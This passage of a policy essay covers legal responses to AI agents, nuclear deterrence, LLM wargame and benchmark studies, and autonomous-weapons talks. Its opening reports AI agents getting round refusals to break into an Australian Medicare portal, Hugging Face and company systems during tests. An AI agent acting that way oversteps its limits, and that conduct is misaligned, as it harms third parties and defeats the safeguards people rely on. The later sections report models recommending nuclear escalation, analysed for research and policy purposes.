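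Other agents have reached real systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI found the Medicare case while reviewing its models' past behaviour after that attack. It has since said that its agents' misbehaviour affected dozens of third parties, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*. The article also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute documented OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during cyber tests. In May, a model from Google's Gemini family got into the systems of three real companies during a security test, as the Ukrainian site bzh.life reported in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*.

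### What Australia could do about it

Australia would have had almost no chance of holding the United States responsible for the agent's acts. OpenAI is a private company, the agent's research into medical spending wasn't an exercise of governmental authority, and there is no sign that the US government instructed or controlled the agent. Even if a US government department had run the agent, Australia would still have needed to show a breach of international law. States disagree about whether entering another government's computers without damaging anything violates its sovereignty, and international law has no general ban on spying.

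Due diligence doesn't help much either, because it depends on what the state knew. OpenAI seems not to have found the incident until August, so the American government can hardly have known about it in June. Australia's own wording is also a problem, because a private company's break-in isn't normally an "internationally wrongful act". The due diligence argument gets stronger with each incident, though, because a government with a large AI developer on its territory now knows that agents sometimes break into foreign systems. If it did nothing, the next victim could plausibly accuse it of not making reasonable efforts. The victim would still have to say what reasonable efforts were, and governments haven't agreed on that.

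Because no state was responsible, Australia had no right to compensation from a state. It also couldn't take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts of retaliation, such as suspending a treaty obligation. Albanese complained directly to Altman.

That left Australian law, under which unauthorised access is a federal offence only if a person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. The agent isn't a person, and no human at OpenAI seems to have known at the time. Courts can also convict a company that authorised or permitted an offence, including through a corporate culture that tolerated it, so prosecutors might have tried to base a case on the missing safeguards. The experts in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) wanted a prosecution, but HeadTopics reports that OpenAI isn't expected to face penalties. When a journalist asked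 whether the company had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, Albanese didn't answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government could have sued for damages, but it had lost little beyond the cost of investigating.

The prime minister's department evidently suspected a gap, because its *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review included whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator, with legislation to follow in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations are for officials to consider reporting requirements and do not create any. For now, companies decide for themselves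 whether to disclose such incidents, although OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

### Intent or conduct?

One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if it developed an AI model that engaged in harmful conduct and hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery, but it requires a human to have committed bribery, which the criminal code defines. Someone would still have to decide what counts as harmful conduct by an AI model.

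One option is to translate human concepts such as intent into terms that fit software. Albanese complained that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", which sounds like a description of intent. A court could define that intent fairly precisely, without deciding whether the agent has a mind, as receiving refusals and then taking steps that could only help with the task by getting round them. Records of the agent's actions might make this easier to prove than a human burglar's intent. Translation also preserves the distinction, which most people care about, between a program that opens a badly labelled public folder by accident and one that gets round access controls.

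The alternative is to forbid the conduct regardless of the state of mind behind it. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take a similar position in a 2024 article, which calls AI programs "risky agents without intentions" and would judge the programs, and the people who use them, by objective standards. Osmond and Jego go further and consider it a mistake for legal definitions to attribute deliberation to a system that predicts text. They want regulators to concentrate on what developers control, such as an agent's instructions, its permissions and the barriers around it. This approach would also avoid a problem in competition law, where price-fixing usually requires an agreement and programs may never make one.

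Some statutes describe the conduct by reference to a hypothetical human. *Superintelligence and Law* quotes wording from new laws in California and New York about AI models whose conduct would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Intent still matters under this wording. Theft normally requires an intention to deprive the owner of something, so a court would have to decide what the hypothetical human intended. California's law avoids the problem for cyberattacks by listing them separately, with no comparison to a human. California uses all of this conduct to define catastrophic risks that large developers must plan for, rather than banning it outright.

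Desai and Riedl treat the law on human agents as a list of harms to prevent, and would rather prevent them through software design than threaten the software with penalties. They are confident largely because programs request data from other computers through interfaces, and the computer on the other end can refuse. The Medicare portal did refuse, but that didn't stop the agent. The portal was an old system due for replacement. A modern one might have stopped the agent, but many governments run old systems.

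A conduct rule with liability for the developer seems better for most cases, including this one, because the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone had a guilty mind. Intent still seems worth translating to AI agents where the law uses it to separate a serious wrong from a minor one. Neither approach settles how much a developer should have foreseen. Osmond and Jego describe an agent's individual steps as inherently unforeseeable to its original developer, but they also blame the developer when an agent reaches data it shouldn't. Both claims can be right if foreseeability is judged by the type of accident rather than the particular one. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted a break-in at an Australian health portal. It was arguable in June 2026 whether they should have expected an agent with web access and reduced safeguards to break in somewhere, and much less so after the Hugging Face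 incident.

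## Nuclear deterrence and the restraint of leaders

Nuclear deterrence has to work beforehand, because no court could put things right after a nuclear war, as it can when it makes a developer pay for harm done by an AI agent. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs the gain, so it depends heavily on who, or what, is weighing the two.

### What deterrence asks of a decision maker

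Suppose a government expects to gain G from an attack and to lose C if the other side retaliates, and puts the probability of retaliation at p. In the simplest version of deterrence theory, it holds back if p × C is greater than G. Nuclear weapons make C so large that even a small p can deter an attack. If a leader values a disputed province a thousandth as much as the country's cities, a 1% chance of losing those cities is ten times the probability needed to deter an attack.

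For p to stay above zero, the victim must still be able to hit back after the attack. This is why nuclear powers put missiles in submarines, on trucks and in hardened silos. Strategists call this ability to hit back assured retaliation, and when two rivals both have it, neither gains by striking first. Assured retaliation doesn't stop all fighting. India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025, with Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, but neither used a nuclear weapon. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes the fighting as a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers.

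The formula assumes a good deal about the decision maker. Someone who doesn't fear losing cities has no reason to care about C. A leader also needs time to check whether a warning is real, because a false alarm makes a peaceful rival look like an attacker. The two sides must also be able to read each other's signals. A threat to retaliate deters the other side only if it believes that holding back will spare it, so each government must be able to tell the other's exercises from preparations for war.

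### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a malfunction. He thought an American attack would begin with hundreds of missiles rather than five, he distrusted the satellite system because it was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently set off the false alarm.

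Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him, so it is hard to say how close the world came to war. But the episode does show that a person can catch an error that nobody foresaw when designing a warning system. A rule telling the software to distrust an attack of only five missiles would have been easy to write, but nobody had thought to write one. Petrov questioned the warning because of what he knew about how a war would probably start.

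A modern AI system might reason the same way, and better sensors might never have raised the alarm. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees possible benefits in planning, maintenance and stronger human oversight, provided that people keep making the critical judgements. But AI could also cause new kinds of false alarm. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese security experts warned in September 2026 that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave leaders minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The intrusion would be real, but leaders might not know whether anyone had ordered it.

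### Finding and disabling nuclear forces

AI could weaken deterrence by shaping or taking over the decision to launch. It could also help one side find and disable the other's weapons, which would be dangerous even if humans made every launch decision.

A disarming attack has to be extremely reliable. If a country has 100 missile launchers on trucks and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, five launchers survive on average, and the chance of destroying all of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI that sifts satellite images raised the attacker's success rate to 99% per launcher, the chance of destroying them all would rise to about 37%.

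This calculation assumes that each launcher survives or fails independently of the others, which may be wrong. The attacker might find one flaw in the command network that it could use to cut off every launcher at once. NTI's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022), from a group that campaigns to reduce nuclear risks, lists warheads, delivery vehicles and early-warning systems as targets that hackers could reach. The number of targets matters too. Britain has four nuclear missile submarines and normally keeps at least one at sea, so an attacker might have to track only one or two vessels.

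The political scientist James Fearon thinks AGI will not overturn nuclear deterrence. In an essay in a RAND collection, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even AGI would give no state a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. The defender can use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect systems from networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. The attacker can't rehearse the whole operation in the real world, so it would be risking its cities on an untested plan.

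The point about testing is strong, because more intelligence doesn't obviously remove the problem. A simulation can only be as good as its information about the other side, which the other side is hiding. Fearon's case seems strongest for the United States and Russia, which have large and varied forces, and weaker for a country with a handful of submarines or launchers.

But deterrence also depends on what leaders believe. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike isn't technically feasible. Miles Brundage warns that a state that thinks its deterrent is about to become useless may feel it has to act first. It might attack the rival's AI programme. It might also put its missiles on higher alert, or arrange for them to launch faster on warning, which would take away the minutes that Petrov used.

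Missile defence adds to these fears, because a defence that couldn't stop a full attack might stop the few missiles left after a first strike. President Trump announced the "Golden Dome" defence programme in January 2025. Perry World House treats it, along with France's plan to enlarge its arsenal, as part of a wider turn by the nuclear powers from cooperation to deterrence. The 2026 conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. The war in Ukraine and China's nuclear build-up explain much of this without AI, but they leave the world more dependent on deterrence just as AI might be making it less stable.

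### Language models in simulated crises

Hardly anyone suggests letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons. But armed forces do use large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, for analysis and planning, and researchers have begun to test what these models would do in a nuclear crisis.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. They picked the action from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other player's choice. Occasionally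 the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose move had changed knew it was an accident.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning smaller weapons on the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side escalated at least as far as threatening a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a severe but lesser move, and the accident rule raised it to all-out war.

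The models also rarely backed down. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

The 95% figure is probably somewhat inflated. Payne counts every action above a certain point on his scale as tactical use or worse, including threats of strategic strikes. In one game Claude chose such a threat and described it as "staying below actual nuclear use". The games also encouraged players to take risks. They had victory conditions, at least one scenario told a player that its opportunity might not come again, and one of the two states had a leader who liked taking risks.

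Deadlines seem to have made a big difference. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. (The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time from that of the story.)

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* gives a much calmer picture. It comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each of eight models answered every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses in total. In the escalation scenarios, the model recommended one of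 five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

The share of escalation answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers chose threats. Fewer than 2% of any model's answers recommended using nuclear weapons, and none of Claude's did.

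A model's answers often changed when only the order of the options changed. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Models chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10%). Jensen and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

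The language a model reasons in can matter even more than the country. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the last move of an invented board game in which only one side had nuclear weapons. Launching them won the game at once, with no possibility of retaliation. In a version where the model's side was far ahead and would win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when the prompt was in English, but in none when it was in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs in English and 13% in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in either language.

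Touchent then tested the language of the reasoning separately from the language of the prompt, using the same version of the game. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. One possible explanation is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. The model's Japanese reasoning did mention moral consequences and lost lives more often, though the prompt mentioned neither. Touchent couldn't inspect the training data, so this remains a guess. Just telling the model to reason in English also raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%.

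### Why the results differ

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, so the difference between models can't explain the whole gap.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power through a whole crisis | Crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and 100% with one |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real country on a single decision | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |
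| Touchent | Make the last move in a board game | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

The tasks measured different things. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected to win and set the probability of retaliation at zero. Deterrence therefore gave no reason to hold back, and only a moral objection or a norm could have stopped a launch. Payne's players did face retaliation, but they were also trying to win, and each aggressive move gave the other side a reason to respond. In the benchmark, models gave advice on one decision, with no score to maximise and no opponent who would respond.

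We therefore cannot infer from these figures how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. The models were also out of date by the end of 2026, and their successors might be more restrained or less. A newer model might detect that it was being tested. A military version would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues say that anyone planning to use such a system should test it separately.

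Neither the benchmark nor Payne's tournament has a human baseline. An earlier wargame by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and responded strongly to changes in the scenario.

Future models seem likely to share these models' sensitivity to how a question is asked. If a deadline, a translation or a second run can change a model's answer, a test that finds the model cautious is weak evidence that it will be cautious in the next crisis. Payne suggests that the models may reason about nuclear war without the dread that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt in 1962. His results fit that explanation, but they would also fit a model that was simply playing a game to win.

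### Is human restraint any stronger?

These comparisons between machines and humans may idealise the humans. People often credit the nuclear taboo, the norm against any use of nuclear weapons, with preventing their use since 1945. If the taboo is weaker than it looks, a model that treats a nuclear strike as just another option may not differ much from the people it advises.

Survey experiments give some support to this objection. *Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Press, Sagan and Valentino, asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was working on a nuclear bomb at a site in Syria. When a nuclear strike and a conventional one were equally likely to destroy the site, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), by Sagan and Valentino, described a war with Iran in which continued ground fighting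 would kill 20,000 more American soldiers. Nearly 60% approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to end the war, and approval was about the same whether the strike would kill 100,000 civilians or two million.

The historical record is also weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. If the chance of nuclear use had been a constant 1% a year, the probability of no use in the 81 years since 1945 would be about 44%. At 3%, it would still be about 8%. So either a strong taboo or a fair amount of luck could have produced this record. NTI counts dozens of close calls over that period.

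Payne also raises the problem of survivorship bias. Historians can study only crises that ended without nuclear use, and those crises may not have put enough pressure on the taboo to break it.

However, a president, unlike someone who approves a nuclear strike in a survey, would have to give the order and live with it. The United States fought long wars in Korea and Vietnam and failed to win either, but it did not use nuclear weapons, even though North Vietnam had none to retaliate with. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who has done the most to develop the idea of the nuclear taboo, argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain such cases.

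The objection probably shows that machines needn't be perfect to match humans, but it isn't very reassuring. If leaders are restrained partly by doubts, delays and advisers who object, rather than by a deep moral prohibition, then a machine that produces a confident answer in seconds could greatly weaken that restraint.

### Threats that nobody can call off

Human restraint can also weaken deterrence by making a threat less believable. Once an enemy has destroyed a country, retaliation won't bring back the dead, and a surviving leader might decide against killing millions more. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a side can strengthen its threat by limiting its own freedom to back down. An automatic launch system would do that, because nobody could decide against retaliating after an attack.

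In 2025, Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in survey experiments with British members of parliament and the British public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia. They found that an automated nuclear threat could seem more credible than one that left the launch to people, and could make respondents more willing to back down. Payne, who cites this work, calls its implications for crisis stability troubling because governments might gain something by giving up control.

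The survey was about an imagined crisis, and a real government might respond to an automated threat by attacking the system that made it. The threat would also be hard to prove, because software is easy to change in secret and a rival would have to trust that there was no off switch. The temptation to automate nuclear threats is older than modern AI. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed its leaders, although former Soviet officers have said that a crew in a bunker still had to approve the launch.

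An automated threat would presumably raise p in the simple formula, but it would also raise the chance of launching by mistake, because someone like Petrov could not call off the launch.

### What states have promised about human control

By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promises differ, and the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* sets out their wording.

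In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 only on human control over the decision itself, and India's statement of February 2026 also covers only decisions. Russia says human judgement plays a decisive role, but it opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the law doesn't define them. Pakistan supports the principle of human control and urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse it.

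Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether a warning was real, not to decide whether to launch. A government could give that job to an AI system without breaking the Biden–Xi statement, as long as a person gave the final order. Whether it would break the 2022 promise would depend on what counts as "critical". SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) finds no shared understanding of "human control" or of "human in the loop", the usual phrase for a system that needs a person's approval to act.

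A person can approve every launch and still have little influence over the decision. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) describes commanders who receive a menu of options from an algorithm and have almost no time to consider anything else. He also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement. The benchmark suggests a further problem, because a president would probably see only one set of recommendations, with no sign that the same model might have left out the nuclear threat if asked again.

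The promises have held fairly well so far. Trump's administration repeated the American one in May 2026, before that year's treaty review conference, although it had abandoned many other international commitments. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that in December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states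 boycotted.

Kimball wants the nuclear powers to make a formal commitment, report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations and accept independent audits. He also proposes technical "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Checking such measures would be harder than counting missiles, because inspectors can't easily tell whether a person or a program wrote a president's briefing, and governments would be very reluctant to show them one. Lin therefore relies partly on limits that states impose on themselves. These are more likely to last than most unverified promises, because a leader who hands the launch decision to a machine gives up personal power over it, whatever the rival does. Leaders have much less reason to refuse a machine that writes the warnings and the options, since it might help them decide faster and with better information.

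## The laws of war and human judgement

Governments have promised much less about human control of conventional weapons than of nuclear ones. Once someone switches on an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. Activists say autonomous drones have already attacked targets in a few conflict zones, though not yet widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The main limits on such weapons come from international humanitarian law, the rules on how to fight, which bind both sides no matter who started the war. Many of these rules depend on somebody's judgement.

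### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on choosing targets. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives, not civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect excessive civilian harm compared with the concrete military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions by doing everything feasible to check the target, choosing weapons and timing that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts distinction and proportionality as customary law.

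Article 57 places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An officer who decides to launch an autonomous weapon still has this duty, but may know very little about the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users probably won't know who or what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

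### A bus on the road to the front

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, mentions a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to ordinary passengers. Suppose an officer watches such a bus through a drone's camera at 9.00, with 30 soldiers aboard, heading for a battle. While it carries them it is a military objective, so the officer may attack it. At 9.10 it stops beside a market, where a strike would probably also kill ten civilians. The law sets no acceptable ratio of civilian deaths to soldiers killed. Whether ten deaths would be excessive depends partly on what difference the soldiers would make at the front, which depends on how the battle is going. If the bus will soon be on an empty road, the officer should wait. If it drops the soldiers off at 9.20 and picks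 up commuters, it is a civilian bus again and the officer must not attack it.

Suppose the officer instead launches an autonomous weapon at 8.00, with instructions to attack troop-carrying buses on that road. The software finds the bus and decides what to do in seconds. It may count the people in the market more accurately than the officer could, and it might wait for the empty road if its programmers gave it that option. But somebody had to decide an hour earlier how many civilian deaths to accept for a busload of soldiers, without knowing how the battle would be going by then. The software also has to detect when the soldiers have got off. Partly for this reason, the ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars, which don't return to civilian use as a bus can.

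As with nuclear launches, a person can approve each strike without exercising much judgement. If software proposes 100 targets an hour, one officer has 36 seconds for each. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and others said the army had decided in advance to accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said it assessed proportionality for each strike. If the report is right, a person decided on every attack, as Article 57 assumes, but exercised little judgement about the particular target.

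### Intent and command responsibility

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires both intent and knowledge for a war crime. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The court's appeals judges have interpreted this as virtual certainty, so knowingly taking a risk isn't normally enough. If the autonomous weapon hit the bus after the commuters had boarded, a case against the officer would probably fail, because the officer meant to kill soldiers and expected to. (Other courts have been tougher. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb troops around Sarajevo, that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.)

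Under Article 28, on command responsibility, a military commander is guilty of crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, but the rule doesn't cover a commander whose weapon goes wrong because of a choice its software made, since it applies only if the forces committed a crime. Software can't commit one, because the court tries only human beings and would find no human intent behind the software's choice.

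The rule is hard to apply even to human troops. The court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, in 2016 over murders, rapes and looting by fighters he had sent to the Central African Republic. The appeals judges acquitted him two years later, partly because they thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of controlling troops abroad.

### The responsibility gap

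The philosopher Robert Sparrow made this kind of problem into a moral argument against autonomous weapons in a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*. In outline, it runs:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly take the blame for wrongful deaths.
2. A truly autonomous weapon will sometimes attack in ways that neither its developers nor its commander could predict or control.
3. It is unfair to blame people for what they couldn't predict or control.
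4. The weapon can't take the blame, because nobody can punish it.
5. So for some deaths nobody can fairly take the blame, and using such weapons is wrong.

The usual reply is that somebody chose to deploy the weapon. A person who releases a weapon without knowing what it will attack has already done something wrong, like someone who drives blindfolded. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a draft by the expert group in the Geneva talks, would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if the user can't anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. A commander then couldn't plead that the weapon was unpredictable, because using an unpredictable weapon would be the violation. Developers could also be to blame if they hid the weapon's faults, and the state would still be responsible for its army's acts.

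This reply deals well with reckless deployment, but less well with careful deployment that goes wrong. Suppose tests show that a weapon hits the wrong target in 1% of attacks, while human crews do so in 3%. A commander who chooses the weapon seems to have acted well, so when it kills a busload of commuters, there may be nobody to blame. But human mistakes often end the same way. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Taken strictly, Sparrow's demand that someone be to blame would also rule out much ordinary warfare.

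AI could make such cases far more common. An army that used the 1% weapon 5,000 times could expect to hit about 50 wrong targets. A criminal court would probably treat these as accidents, even though the commander would be virtually certain that some would happen, which looks like the knowledge Article 30 requires. Expecting errors isn't the same as directing an attack at civilians, and armies already fight knowing that their crews make mistakes. Compensation from the state and a duty to withdraw weapons that keep making errors would suit these cases better than looking for a guilty person.

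Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. This is roughly right about criminal punishment but too strong about states, which can pay compensation for harm that no individual controlled.

### Could machines obey the law better?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, and it won't take revenge when a fellow soldier is killed. Arkin cites a US Army survey from Iraq in 2006, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. At a September 2026 meeting to prepare for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*,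 Russia similarly told other governments that autonomous weapons have big advantages for humanitarian law, according to an automatic transcript.

Arkin's case seems plausible for attacks on ships and radars but is weaker for attacks on people, because a soldier who is badly wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and recognising this requires interpreting behaviour. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people wouldn't carry a significant risk of violations. Armies haven't published the error rates that would settle the question. A robot's restraint would also depend on the limits its army set, and it would follow those limits even if they were unlawful, while some soldiers would refuse. Arkin has supported a moratorium until robots can meet his standard.

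### Existing law or new limits?

Russia argues that existing law is enough. It accepts that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans must control them, but wants each state to decide how. Existing law does provide one safeguard: Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) stresses that these reviews are already a legal duty for many states. But each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and an update after the review can change how an autonomous weapon chooses targets. The United States listed the review of modified systems among the questions the United Nations talks still had to resolve.

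The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Unlike the older rules, the ban on targeting people would not require anyone to weigh soldiers against civilians in seconds, because such weapons would be illegal whatever the circumstances. Compliance would be hard to check, though, since the difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting.

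### The talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. They held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the expert group (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). A review conference in December 2021 ended without progress after Japan, the United States and others blocked steps towards binding rules, according to The Japan Times (2021).

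In October 2023 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president called for a treaty by 2026. The parties agreed only that the group should keep collecting ideas until then, as Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted a report by consensus in September 2026. The report defines autonomous weapons and affirms that complying with the law requires human judgement and control. The definition is fairly broad. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a weapon is still autonomous if a person chooses only a class of targets and the weapon picks among them.

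To reach consensus, the group accepted changes that removed references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Russia, the United States and others had insisted on these changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The December draft had also said that states "shall refrain" from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair deleted that paragraph on 3 September because the group couldn't agree on its wording. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, he explained that some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had.

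During one week of talks in March, the number of states in favour of negotiating a treaty on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation. By September it was 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Those 70 are a majority, but they can't overrule a single objector.

At the review conference in November, Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. In *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, Stanciuc (2026) cites two EU diplomats who said that the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Stanciuc also reports that supporters of a treaty softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing. On 21 November negotiators announced a deal. The expert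 group will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, who had wanted treaty negotiations to begin, told reporters that diplomats were very slow.

### The General Assembly and the record so far

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. In 2025 an Assembly resolution asked the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiating one, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. These resolutions aren't binding, but the Assembly could open treaty negotiations itself, as it did for the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons.

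India and South Africa have warned against moving or duplicating the talks. Doing so could produce a treaty without the main military powers, though such a treaty might still have some effect. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, yet it made the weapon disreputable in much of the world. Since late 2025, however, five countries that border Russia have left the landmine ban.

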